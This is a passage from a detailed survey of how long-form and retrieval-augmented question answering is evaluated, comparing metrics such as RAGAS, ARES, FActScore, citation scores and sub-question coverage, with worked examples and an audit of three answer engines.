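The best model scored 26.4 on Disambig-F1 and 43.0 on ROUGE-L, which gives a DR of 33.7. Human writers who had the list of readings reached a DR of 61.8.

The results show why a second component is needed. One system returned a retrieved Wikipedia passage, 197 words long on average, and included 45.0% of the short answers. A model that wrote a 63-word answer from a passage included only 33.6%, but human judges rated the two about equally overall, with the shorter answers slightly ahead.

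Disambig-F1 had a correlation of 0.994 with human judgments of how many readings of a question were answered, compared with 0.724 for ROUGE-L. These correlations are inflated because they come from 45 questions and six sets of answers, two of them written by people, which made many of the comparisons easy.

When people wrote answers without seeing the list and looked up the interpretations of the question themselves, they included only 51.8% of the listed short answers. Either they missed a great deal, or the list contained interpretations that a careful writer wouldn't think worth including, and it's impossible to tell which from the score. The score also works only if every facet has a short answer that a program can look for, which is true of election winners but not of the causes of baldness.

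### Good answers differ in content

Strict correctness assumes that a good answer has the same content as the reference. Low word-overlap scores don't disprove this, because the same content can be expressed in different words. In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026), four open-source models answered 11,515 questions from Reddit, and all four scored below 1% on BLEU-4, which measures overlap in runs of up to four words. These scores don't show whether the answers were excellent or useless.

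The baldness example is better evidence because the two answers gave different explanations. The human answer was highly upvoted, and ELI5 uses such answers as references. An evaluator applying strict correctness would have marked GPT-3's answer down for differing from the human one, although the expert thought GPT-3's was better.

Different answers to an open-ended question are rarely equally good, and experts do prefer some to others. But strict correctness measures distance from one particular answer, so it predicts quality only if that reference is close to the best answer available.

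### A correct addition can lower the score

Suppose an evaluator had picked Answer B from the invented vegetable example earlier, with its eight claims, as the reference. Answer C repeats B and adds two supported claims on cost and taste, so it fails exact match. Its claim precision against the reference is 8/10 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89, while a copy of B gets 1. Scoring against the list of six facets instead puts C ahead, because it addresses five and B addresses four. Matching the reference also gives the copy full credit for the one claim in B that the passages do not support.

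Measuring only recall would remove the penalty, because C would score 1. But B would also score 1, so C would get no credit for its additional content.

Using more references is a more promising fix, and ELI5 has about 12 human answers for each validation question. But the usual method compares the answer with each reference separately and keeps the best score, without combining their content. If two references make six claims each with no overlap, an answer containing all twelve has a recall of 1 and a precision of 6/12 against either, so its best F1 is 0.67. An answer that copies one reference gets an F1 of 1. To reward the fuller answer, the evaluator has to merge the references into a single list of points, which is most of what scoring coverage requires.

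### One verdict hides what is missing

A yes-or-no verdict needs a threshold. If an answer passes when it contains no errors and broadly agrees with the reference, GPT-3's answer on baldness might pass without mentioning genetics. If an answer must contain everything in the reference, one that covers five of six points fails along with one that covers none. TREC had a similar problem when most runs scored zero on most questions because the lists of vital nuggets were short.

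To fix the system, a developer also needs to know which point is missing. Asking people which of two answers they prefer doesn't show this either. *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering* (2024) criticizes earlier preference studies for this reason. For that paper, experts instead marked the faulty passages in answers to 698 questions.

This argument applies only to binary verdicts. Graded scores such as token F1 can distinguish an answer that covers five points from one that covers none, but they don't identify the missing point.

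### Some questions are disputed

A reference answer usually takes one position. If informed people disagree, a competent answer that takes another position, or describes several, will not match it. Xu and colleagues' experts disagreed with each other, but that is only weak evidence that this happens often, because they were choosing between answers and mostly disagreed about which qualities mattered.

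*How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022) found that in around 10% of the ELI5 answers it examined, the writer rejected something the question took for granted. An answer that accepts the premise and one that rejects it cannot both match the same reference. Often one of them is wrong, and a careful reference is then a fair test. A single reference is a worse guide when the premise itself is disputed. An evaluator could handle that case by listing the main positions as facets, but would have to decide which positions to include.

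### Would an LLM judge solve the problem?

These scores compare words, but a language model can compare meanings, which largely solves the wording problem. On factoid questions, *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* found an LLM judge to be a reasonable substitute for human evaluation.

*Understanding the gap in evaluation frameworks and metrics for RAG-based question-answering system* (Mehta, Ojo and Curry, 2026) tests how metrics handle different kinds of rewording. The researchers used a language model to alter reference answers, for example by swapping in synonyms, adding a negation or changing a number. They then measured how often each metric scored a version that kept the meaning above one that changed it, where guessing would give 0.5. An LLM judge reached 0.828 on synonyms and 0.695 on negation. One variant of BERTScore scored 0.297 on negation,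 and token F1 fell to 0.111 on numbers, because changing 100 to 101 leaves nearly every word the same. With 500 examples spread over nine conditions, the exact values are uncertain, but they are consistent with what one would expect from the formulas.

LLM judges have also made mistakes. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* found that extra material in an answer could sway a judge built on GPT-3.5. Newer models are probably better at this, so we can assume, for the sake of argument, a judge that never misreads a sentence.

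If that judge is given Answer B as the reference and Answer C to evaluate, it can detect that C contains everything in B and adds claims about cost and taste. But it can't determine from the reference whether those claims are useful or padding, or that both answers omit added salt. Human annotators have the same problem. For *LFQA-E* (2024), they first picked out the key information in a reference and then looked for similar statements in each answer. They could recognize paraphrases, but the reference still determined what they looked for.

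The judge could use its own knowledge and treat cost as important, which may well produce a better verdict. But it would then be grading the answer against its own standard of completeness rather than against the reference. Unless someone writes that standard down, nobody can check it or apply it consistently to the next system.

Evaluators could also ask experts to write far more complete references. This would help, and it would leave little difference between a reference and a list of facets. Ru and colleagues' claim recall already treats a reference as a list of claims. But prose contains more than the essential points. According to *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, about half of the sentences in long answers do something other than answer the question directly, such as giving an example or background. Recall over all the claims in a reference would require every system to reproduce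 the reference's examples, so someone still has to mark which claims matter.

### Where right or wrong still applies

Checking facts still matters, and strict correctness still suits the short-answer questions that Brehme and colleagues describe, including factoid questions and those answered with a number or a yes or no. The prompt that *LFQA-HP-1M* uses to select long-form questions first excludes these, along with direct calculations and requests for code. An evaluator could use a similar filter to decide which questions to score against a reference.

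A single answer can also contain some claims that can be marked right or wrong and other parts that need a different measure. One of Xu and colleagues' experts rejected an answer on blood clots partly because it claimed that blood thinners break clots down, which they do not. The expert was right to mark that claim wrong, but the verdict applies only to that claim. ASQA similarly checks the answer for each reading of a question against a known name or date, and uses other scores for the explanation that connects those answers.

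Choi, Yun and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between whole questions in *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*. In their benchmark, questions that have a single focus or take several steps of reasoning typically have a definitive answer, while questions with several aspects have more than one valid answer. A judge that recognises paraphrases should do better than containment on questions with a definitive answer. When several answers are valid, the evaluator first needs to decide what the answer ought to contain.

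## 2023 to 2024: faithfulness and relevance scores and what they leave out

By 2023, many people evaluating RAG systems had no reference answers. A company building an assistant for its own manuals had to choose a retriever, a language model, a chunk size and a prompt, and would ideally retest the system after every change. Public datasets did not cover its documents, and specialists would have needed a long time to write good answers. A score that required only the question, the retrieved passages and the system's answer was therefore very attractive.

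### RAGAS: three scores without a reference

In *Ragas*, Es, James and colleagues (2023) proposed three such scores, usually written RAGAS, and released them as software that works with LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building RAG systems. The original version computes the scores mostly by prompting GPT-3.5.

To measure faithfulness, the language model first rewrites the answer as a list of short statements, with at least one for each sentence. It then compares each statement with the retrieved passages, briefly explains whether the passages support it, and gives a yes or a no.

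faithfulness = statements that the passages support / all statements in the answer

Answer relevance works backwards. The model sees only the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. An embedding model then turns these questions and the user's original question into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The score is the average cosine similarity between the original question q and the generated questions, where a value near 1 means that two vectors point in almost the same direction:

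answer relevance = (1/n) × sum for i from 1 to n of sim(q, qᵢ)

If an answer about frozen vegetables drifts into a discussion of freezer repair, the generated questions should drift too, and the score should fall.

The third score, context relevance, concerns the retriever. The model copies out the sentences from the passages that could help answer the question.

context relevance = copied sentences / all sentences in the passages

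To test the scores, Es and colleagues built a dataset called WikiEval from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page and answered it with the page's introduction in its prompt. For each score, the researchers then paired the original answer or passage with a worse one. For faithfulness, ChatGPT answered without seeing the page. For answer relevance, they told it to answer "in an incomplete manner". For context relevance, they added loosely related sentences to the passage. Two people chose the better item in each pair, and the table shows how often each automatic method's choice matched theirs.

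| Method | Faithfulness | Answer relevance | Context relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAGAS | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| ChatGPT gives marks from 0 to 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT picks the better item | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Splitting the answer into statements clearly helped. But the faithfulness test was easy, because ChatGPT's training data ended before the events in question, so its answers without the page were guesses. The answer relevance figure comes from only 50 pairs, so it is uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way.

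### ARES adds trained judges and error bars

RAGAS uses the same handwritten prompts for every collection of documents and does not estimate how often its judgments are wrong. Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, tried to fix both problems. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes questions and answers from the passages in the collection. It also produces bad examples, such as answers taken from other passages and answers that contradict the right one.
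2. These examples train three small judge models, which give yes-or-no verdicts on context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance.
3. People label at least 150 or so examples, and a statistical method called prediction-powered inference uses the labels to correct the judges' average verdicts.

In its simplest form, the correction subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled examples:

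corrected score = judge's pass rate on all answers - (judge's pass rate on labelled answers - human pass rate on labelled answers)

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 2,000 answers. On the 200 that people have labelled, the judge passes 78% and people pass 74%. The judge is too lenient by four points, so the corrected estimate is 76%. The method also gives a confidence interval. In a test on real RAG systems, the intervals averaged 7.4 points wide for context relevance and 6.1 for answer relevance, so a two-point difference between systems would be weak evidence that one is better.

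The correction applies to averages, so individual verdicts can still be unreliable. On one set of dialogue responses, the ARES judge classified only 62.5% correctly, but the estimated share of faithful responses was 47.8%, close to the true 45.8%.

ARES ranked systems more accurately than RAGAS did in most of the tests, but these tests provide little evidence about completeness. Most used mock systems, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues assembled by mixing good and bad examples in known proportions. The bad answers came from elsewhere in Wikipedia, so they were irrelevant rather than incomplete. The test on real systems used the containment metric, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the dataset's short answer. The judges' training examples included irrelevant and contradictory answers but no accurate but incomplete ones.

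### Citation recall and precision

A reader of a cited answer can check it only if the citations support the text. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check this for four commercial search engines: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. They sent 1,450 queries to each engine and calculated two proportions:

citation recall = sentences that their citations fully support / sentences that need a citation

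citation precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations

Their rules require a citation for nearly every sentence, including obvious ones. A citation that supports only part of a sentence can still count towards precision. In their example, a sentence lists better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol as benefits of cycling, and cites one page for each. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but together they do, so both citations count.

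On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. People still rated the answers about 4.5 out of 5 for both fluency and usefulness. Engines with higher citation precision tended to have lower usefulness ratings, with a correlation of -0.96. This is weak evidence of a general rule because it comes from the averages of just four engines, but Liu and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation. An engine that copies its sources closely will have accurate citations even when the copied text does not address the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution.

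Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated both measures in a benchmark called ALCE, using an entailment model, which decides whether one text follows from another. A sentence has a citation recall of 1 if it follows from its cited passages together, and 0 otherwise. When a sentence is supported, one of its citations fails on precision only if the cited passage does not support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support it without that one. The model's verdicts matched human ones 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision. Some of the precision errors occurred because the model has no category for partial support.

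### FActScore counts true facts

Faithfulness and citation scores check an answer against the passages the system retrieved or cited. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) instead check it against an independent source that users trust. They asked language models for biographies of 183 people, split each biography into "atomic facts" with one piece of information each, and had people look up every fact in Wikipedia.

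FActScore = average, over the answered prompts, of (facts that the source supports / all facts in the answer)

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built automatic versions that retrieve Wikipedia passages and use a language model to check each fact. For each system, at least one version came within two points of the human score, but the best version varied by system.

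FActScore gives every fact equal weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, restates this assumption. Min and colleagues chose biographies partly because the facts in them are specific and rarely disputed. They warn that the method does not suit debatable subjects or sources that contradict each other, which rules out many open-ended questions.

### Leaving things out costs nothing

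Like precision, all of these measures of support divide by something in the answer, such as its claims, sentences or citations, so omissions do not affect them. The invented vegetable answers show what follows from this:

| Answer | Supported claims | Faithfulness | Facets addressed | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, freezing losses only | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 1 of 6 | 0.17 |
| B, broader | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
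| C, B plus cost and taste | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 5 of 6 | 0.83 |

The narrowest answer, A, scores highest because it contains no claims about storage, cooking or added salt that could be wrong. Adding more claims would not raise its score. If s of an answer's n claims are supported, one more supported claim changes the score from s/n to (s + 1)/(n + 1), which is an increase only when s is smaller than n. Once the score is 1, further claims leave it unchanged if they are all supported and lower it otherwise.

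Stopping early would tend to raise real systems' FActScores too. Min and colleagues found that facts near the end of a biography were significantly less accurate than those near the beginning. Refusing to answer does not lower the score, because the average leaves out unanswered prompts. ChatGPT declined about 14% of prompts.

Two families of open models, Alpaca and Vicuna, had very similar FActScores at the same size, but the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model gave about 51 facts per biography and the Alpaca model of that size about 17. Min and colleagues state that FActScore measures precision and not recall, and they recommend reporting the number of facts and the refusal rate with it. Those numbers would distinguish Vicuna from Alpaca, but they would not show what is missing from the paper's example biography of Mary I of England, which is accurate and fairly detailed but never explains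 how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

Citation recall has the same gap despite its name, because it measures the share of the answer's sentences that their citations support. Gao and colleagues showed this on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, by returning the first two sentences of the top retrieved passage and citing that passage. This scored 98.7 out of 100 on both citation measures, far above ChatGPT's 73.6 for recall and 72.5 for precision. But the copied sentences contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT's answers. ALCE reports this third measure separately, which exposes the shortcut.

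For the ELI5 questions, ALCE measures content by having a language model extract three claims from the reference answer and calculating the share that appear in the system's answer. One experiment generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the best citation recall. Average citation recall rose from 51.1 to 69.3, but the share of reference claims slipped from 12.0% to 11.4%, so better citations evidently did not make the answers fuller. ChatGPT included more of the claims without retrieved passages (18.6%) than with them, although its citation recall was only 15.5 when the researchers added citations afterwards.

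Context relevance has an equivalent gap on the retrieval side. If the retriever returns a single sentence that helps with one facet, the score is 1, even if the retriever missed the passages on the other five facets.

### Why answer relevance does not repair this

Es and colleagues intended answer relevance to catch incomplete answers, and in their test it usually did. It could plausibly catch Answer A, because a model given five claims about freezing might generate the question "How does freezing affect the nutrients in vegetables?", which is noticeably different from "Are fresh or frozen vegetables healthier?".

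Answer relevance fails when an answer states the topic clearly but says little about it. The one-sentence answer "Fresh and frozen vegetables are about equally healthy" addresses none of the six facets, but almost anyone could guess the question from it, so its answer relevance would be close to 1. If a retrieved passage contains the same claim, the answer's faithfulness is also 1. Answer C might even score lower on relevance, because its claims about cost and taste could lead a model to generate a broader question than the user's. Answer relevance compares questions, and a question does not list what a good answer would contain.

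Ru and colleagues tested RAGAS and several alternatives against the human comparisons used for RAGChecker, their claim-based framework. Across the 280 pairs of answers, they measured how well the difference between the two answers' scores tracked people's opinions of which answer was more complete. TruLens, another evaluation toolkit, prompts a language model directly for a relevance score.

| Score | Uses a reference answer | Correlation with judgments of completeness |
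| --- | --- | --- |
| RAGAS faithfulness | No | 0.05 |
| RAGAS answer relevance | No | 0.09 |
| ARES answer relevance | No | 0.20 |
| TruLens answer relevance | No | 0.37 |
| RAGAS answer correctness | Yes | 0.36 |
| ROUGE-L | Yes | 0.48 |
| RAGAS answer similarity | Yes | 0.53 |
| RAGChecker | Yes | 0.61 |
| Another person | Not applicable | 0.72 |

With 280 pairs, the first two correlations are too small to distinguish from zero. The ARES result is more interesting because the prompt in this comparison asked whether the answer addressed all aspects of the question. Asking about "all aspects" without listing them does not seem to have helped much, at least with Llama 3 70B, the model Ru and colleagues used. A stronger model would presumably do better, but it would still have to identify the aspects itself.

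The comparison favours scores that use a reference. The annotators judged answers with the help of GPT-4 critiques that compared each answer with the reference, which probably swayed their judgments towards it. This may be why even ROUGE-L did well, although Krishna and colleagues had shown that repeating the question could inflate its scores. The bias makes it hard to measure the gap between scores that use a reference and those that don't, but a correlation of 0.05 is still poor for faithfulness.

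Results for whole systems show the same pattern. Ru and colleagues combined four language models with BM25, a standard keyword-based retriever. The GPT-4 system had the lowest faithfulness of the four, at 87.9%, but the highest recall of the reference's claims, at 49.7%. The Llama 3 70B system scored 93.2% on faithfulness and 44.9% on recall. Choosing the most faithful system would have meant choosing one that left out more of the reference's claims than the GPT-4 system did.

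### Faithful to a wrong source

The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) notes that a faithful answer can still be false if the passage is wrong. In an example from FActScore's error analysis, Perplexity wrote that the film *Kick* had won its director "various" awards for a debut. A table in Wikipedia listed only one award, but a sentence elsewhere in Wikipedia made the same mistake. A faithfulness check against that sentence alone would have approved the claim.

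Conversely, a correct claim drawn from the model's training data lowers faithfulness if no retrieved passage mentions it, so the unsupported claim in Answer B could be true.

Liu and colleagues accept this limit and say that they measure verifiability rather than factuality. That is a reasonable aim, since a reader who can find the source can judge it. But it depends on readers checking sources, and Liu and colleagues doubt that they always will when an answer sounds helpful and confident. A citation may also be a poor sign of accuracy. In Perplexity's biographies, 36.0% of supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6% of unsupported ones.

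### Bringing the reference back

An evaluator who has a reference answer can measure omissions, and several scores do so. Context recall, a later addition to RAGAS, is the share of the reference's claims that the retrieved passages support. Ru and colleagues call the same proportion claim recall and add a second one, context utilization, for the generator:

claim recall = reference claims in the passages / all reference claims

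context utilization = reference claims in both the passages and the answer / reference claims in the passages

Three measures help show whether retrieval or generation caused an omission: the share of reference claims found in the retrieved passages, the share of those claims that the answer uses, and the share of all reference claims that the answer contains. With the better of the two retrievers that Ru and colleagues tested, the passages contained 83.5% of the reference claims on average, and GPT-4 used 60.4% of those. Its answers contained 53.0% of all reference claims. Very roughly, 70% of the missing claims were already in the prompt. GPT-4's faithfulness was 92.9%, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen little to fix.

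When Ru and colleagues told the model in the prompt to use the passages more fully and ignore noise, context utilization rose from 59.2% to 63.7%. But the share of claims that came from the passages and did not match the reference also rose, from 35.4% to 38.1%.

RAGChecker counts such claims as noise, which is fair if the reference is complete. For open-ended questions it often isn't, so supported additions like those in Answer C can count as noise. In most of this benchmark's ten subject areas, the references are also limited to what the source passages contained, because GPT-4 wrote them by expanding short answers that people had marked in those passages.

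Answer correctness, another RAGAS score, combines an answer's factual overlap with a reference and its overall similarity in meaning. It correlated less with completeness than similarity alone did, perhaps because it penalizes added facts. Similarity alone did almost as well as RAGChecker, and slightly better when Ru and colleagues correlated ranks instead of raw values. However, similarity is a single number, so it cannot show which point is missing.

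These scores suit fields where a specialist can say what a full answer contains. *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025), for instance, uses RAGChecker's recall to measure completeness. The scores are less useful to the company with no reference answers.

### Recall up to K facts

SAFE, a fact-checking method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, offers a way to reward fuller answers without a reference. It sets a target number of facts, K, and treats an answer that reaches the target as complete. *VERISCORE* (2024) adopts the formula and sets K to the median number of facts in all the models' answers to questions of the same kind. With S supported facts in an answer,

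precision = S / all facts in the answer

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall at K / (precision + recall at K)

An answer with no supported facts scores 0. VERISCORE checks facts by searching the web, and this example assumes that the search supports the same claims about vegetables as the retrieved passages do. A new answer, D, makes eight supported claims, all about the nutrients that vegetables lose in freezing. The median number of claims in the four answers is eight, so K is 8.

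| Answer | Precision | Recall at 8 | F1 at 8 | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| D | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

This ranks the first three answers better than faithfulness does, with A now last and C ahead of B. But D gets full marks for addressing a single facet in detail. The formula counts facts without regard to which facts they are, so three more vitamins count as much as storage, cooking and salt.

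K is also awkward to choose because it depends on which other systems are in the comparison. If several long-winded systems are added, the median rises and a concise answer scores lower even though it hasn't changed. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports the number of supported facts instead. It adds a separate check on helpfulness so that a model cannot do well by producing true but irrelevant statements. Researchers still use the formula. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) applies it with GPT-5 as the judge and describes the recall part as a measure of helpfulness, including "sufficient coverage and completeness". Answer D shows why this description overstates what the recall part measures.

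### Use and criticism in 2025 and 2026

RAGAS has stayed popular mostly because it needs no human annotations, which was also its original appeal. *QuIM-RAG* (2025), which introduces a retrieval method, cites this advantage and notes that RAGAS fits into common toolkits. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts RAGAS to systems that also retrieve images, audio and video. That version compares each statement with one document at a time because context length is limited, so a statement that combines facts from two documents could fail even if both facts are correct.

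The tests behind these scores are also still in use. *RAG-Zeval* (2025) evaluates newer methods on WikiEval and on the 280 pairs from Ru and colleagues. RAGAS already agreed with people 95% of the time on the faithfulness part of WikiEval, so newer methods have little room to show progress there.

Work on citation scoring has focused on judging more accurately whether a source supports a statement. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, describes proposals to replace ALCE's entailment model with a general language model and to score single claims instead of whole sentences. Both changes should help when a source only partly supports a statement, but the scores still cover only what the answer says and don't measure what it omits.

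Completeness has received less attention than faithfulness or relevance. The survey by Brehme and colleagues, whose literature search ended in November 2024, lists the papers that used an LLM judge to score RAG answers directly. Ten scored faithfulness, ten relevance and four completeness. Only six studies in the survey compared LLM judges with people. A 2026 comparison found that scores from both RAGAS and RAGChecker matched human judgments less closely on open-ended questions.

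Xie and colleagues call faithfulness and relevance "surface-level metrics". The label undersells faithfulness, since an invented claim is a serious fault and the faithfulness score is a practical way to find one. Their main complaint is that neither score measures whether the answer covers the question, and the evidence supports this.

Coverage can be measured without listing everything a good answer should contain. The TREC assessors of 2003 worked from incomplete lists and still ranked systems fairly consistently, because a list only needs enough of the important points to distinguish fuller answers from thinner ones. The best argument for leaving coverage out is that nobody can write a complete list. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses recall at K on the grounds that defining the complete set of expected facts is infeasible for long answers on open subjects.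 Even the assessors' incomplete lists took too much work to write for every new question.

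## 2024: measuring how many sub-questions an answer addresses

In October 2024, Xie and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to write the lists. It breaks a question into about 20 sub-questions, sorts them by importance and checks which ones an answer addresses. Like RAGAS, the method needs no reference answer, so an evaluator can apply it to a new question straight away, but it also measures omissions, which RAGAS does not. The paper appeared at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2025.

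### Questions that take research

The questions came from a dataset of about 96,000 search queries, which Rosset, Chung and colleagues describe in *Researchy Questions* (2024). They define a "researchy" question as a non-factoid question that has no single correct answer, takes substantial research and needs more than a paragraph to answer. Examples include "are anti smoking ads effective" and "how did christianity affect the roman empire".

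Such questions are a small part of what people search for. Rosset and colleagues started with at least a billion queries from the logs of a commercial search engine, dating from July 2021 to August 2022. They used rules and classifiers to narrow these to 15.7 million general-knowledge questions, leaving out topics such as shopping, coding and medicine. Only about 1 million of these were non-factoid, and only 146,000 of the non-factoid questions seemed to need sub-questions. Removing duplicates and defective or risky questions left the final 96,000. People put more effort into these queries, clicking on an average of 6.3 different pages per query, compared with 1.9 for queries in general. Part of that gap comes from the filter, which required clicks on at least two pages.

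Rosset and colleagues also had GPT-4 write sub-questions for the whole dataset. It wrote 14.3 per question on average, compared with 9.7 for a sample of ELI5 questions and 3.8 for HotpotQA. They admit they have no good way to measure the quality of a set of sub-questions. This matters because a model may find a "pivotal" fact, meaning one surprising enough to change the answer, only by asking the right sub-question. For the question of whether the death penalty should be legal, their example is that enforcing it in the United States costs millions more than life imprisonment. If GPT-4 writes the list from memory and doesn't include a sub-question about cost, an answer that omits cost is not penalized.

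Rosset and colleagues suggest that working backwards from the pages people clicked on might produce better sub-questions. In *DeepResearchGym*, Ning, Coelho and colleagues (2025) later used those pages in a similar way to extract the points that a report should contain. Covering these points was the hardest part of the task for the systems they tested. GPT-4's sub-questions are also still used. For example, *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (2026) trains a retriever on them.

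### Writing the list and sorting it

Xie and colleagues hand-picked 200 of the questions that had several aspects and required several steps of reasoning. They then prompted GPT-4 to write a new list for each, with "around 20 sub-questions" relevant to answering the question fully. This produced about 4,000 sub-questions.

A second prompt sorts the sub-questions into core, background and follow-up. Core sub-questions must answer at least part of the main question, background ones provide optional context, and follow-up ones may go beyond the main question. Xie and colleagues used two prompts because asking directly for sub-questions of each type gave repetitive lists that often disagreed with how people sorted them.

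One of the published lists is for the question "How can human activity affect the carbon cycle?":

| Type | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core | 12 | How does deforestation affect the carbon cycle? |
| Background | 3 | What are the main components of the carbon cycle? |
| Follow-up | 5 | What policies can be implemented to reduce carbon emissions? |

Some items on this list overlap more than others. Burning fossil fuels, energy production and industrial processes are separate core items, but a paragraph about coal-fired power stations and steelworks might address all three. Deforestation, reforestation and changes in land use overlap in the same way. An answer can therefore get credit for several items by discussing one subject that GPT-4 happened to split up.

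The difference between types can also be small. On this list, the effect of carbon dioxide on global warming is a core sub-question, while the influence of the carbon cycle on climate change is a follow-up.

To find out how well people agree on the types, Xie and colleagues had five annotators sort 200 sub-questions and treated the majority's choice as correct. The average annotator matched the majority 74.6% of the time. Agreement was 79.2% for follow-up sub-questions, 76.8% for core ones and 64.3% for background ones. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority. For the question "Why has the natural gas price increased recently?", some annotators considered the current level of gas reserves core and others considered it background. Either choice is defensible, and the right one probably depends on what the reader already knows.

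GPT-4 matched the majority 77.5% of the time without examples in its prompt and 84.8% with them. It therefore agreed with the majority more often than the typical annotator did, which is a good reason to let it sort the sub-questions. Even with examples, it sorted about 15% of them differently from the majority, or three on a list of 20. Using the majority view also hides disagreement among annotators. A reader who already understands the gas market will get the same list as one who doesn't, although they need different answers.

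### Checking whether a text addresses a sub-question

GPT-4 also checks which sub-questions a text addresses. It receives one sub-question and a text, which can be a finished answer or a single retrieved passage. It decides whether any part of the text can answer the sub-question and, if so, copies out that part. Xie and colleagues then calculate coverage separately for each type of sub-question.

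On 100 samples, GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones 83% of the time. With so few samples, the true rate could be about seven points higher or lower. How good 83% is also depends on the share of sub-questions the texts addressed. If they addressed only a third, always answering "no" would match the human verdicts 67% of the time.

The more serious limit is that an answer can get credit for addressing a sub-question incorrectly, because the prompt does not ask GPT-4 to compare the text with any evidence. A false statement that freezing destroys nearly all the vitamins in vegetables would address the sub-question about nutrients lost in freezing as well as an accurate statement would. The invented Answer B would get full credit for the effect of cooking even if its one unsupported claim were all it said about cooking. A faithfulness check would catch that claim.

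### Auditing three answer engines

Xie and colleagues applied the method to three commercial products that search the web and write cited answers: You.com, Perplexity and Bing Chat. They put the 200 questions to each one and asked for about 300 words. They also downloaded the web pages that the engines cited and checked these for the same sub-questions. The core sub-questions divided into the four possible cases as follows:

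| Where the core sub-question appears | You.com | Perplexity | Bing Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer and cited pages | 33% | 45% | 42% |
| Answer only | 9% | 9% | 7% |
| Cited pages only | 32% | 18% | 25% |
| Neither | 26% | 28% | 26% |

Four of the paper's six metrics come straight from these cases. Two of them are the coverage rates of the answer and of the cited pages. For You.com, the answers covered 33 + 9 = 42% of core sub-questions, and the pages covered 33 + 32 = 65%. The other two are ratios that help locate the fault:

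use of retrieved content = in answer and pages / (in answer and pages + in pages only)

retrieval's share of omissions = in neither / (in neither + in pages only)

You.com's use of retrieved content was therefore 33 / (33 + 32), or 51%. Retrieval's share of its omissions was 26 / (26 + 32), or 45%, which means that the cited pages did not address 45% of the core sub-questions that its answers missed. The same sums for all three engines give:

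| | You.com | Perplexity | Bing Chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core sub-questions in the answer | 42% | 54% | 49% |
| Background sub-questions in the answer | 20% | 20% | 14% |
| Follow-up sub-questions in the answer | 14% | 17% | 9% |
| Core sub-questions in the cited pages | 65% | 63% | 67% |
| Use of retrieved core content | 51% | 71% | 63% |
| Retrieval's share of core omissions | 45% | 61% | 51% |

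The engines addressed core sub-questions far more often than the other types, as a reader would want. Most of this selection seems to have happened during writing rather than search. You.com's cited pages covered 65% of both core and background sub-questions, but its answers covered 42% of the core ones and 20% of the background ones.

Even so, the answers missed about half of the core sub-questions, and much of the missing material was in pages that the engines had cited. You.com's answers omitted 49% of the core sub-questions addressed in the pages it cited, compared with 37% for Bing Chat and 29% for Perplexity. The cited pages covered core sub-questions at nearly the same rate for all three engines, so Perplexity led in coverage because it used more of the relevant material in its pages.

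The proportion of core sub-questions in neither the answer nor the retrieved pages is a better guide to how much an engine might gain from better search than retrieval's share of omissions. That proportion was almost the same for every engine, between 26% and 28%. Xie and colleagues read a high retrieval share as potential for improvement through better retrieval, and Perplexity had the highest, at 61%. But its share was higher mainly because it left less of its retrieved material unused, so retrieval failures made up more of the omissions that remained.

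The remaining two metrics concern repetition and order. To measure repetition, Xie and colleagues compared the share of retrieved passages that covered a core sub-question when the answer addressed it with the share when it did not. The difference was 53 percentage points for Perplexity, 39 for Bing Chat and 11 for You.com. They interpret a large difference as a sign that an engine prioritizes core knowledge. It might equally mean that the engine repeats whatever most of its sources mention, which would be a drawback if an important point appeared in only one source.

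For the other metric, Xie and colleagues measured where each answer starts to address each sub-question, as a percentage of the answer's length. They then subtracted the average position of core and background material from that of follow-up material. The gap was 60 points for Bing Chat, 45 for Perplexity and 36 for You.com. They treat a larger gap as better because they assume that readers prefer the essentials first.

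### How far to trust the audit

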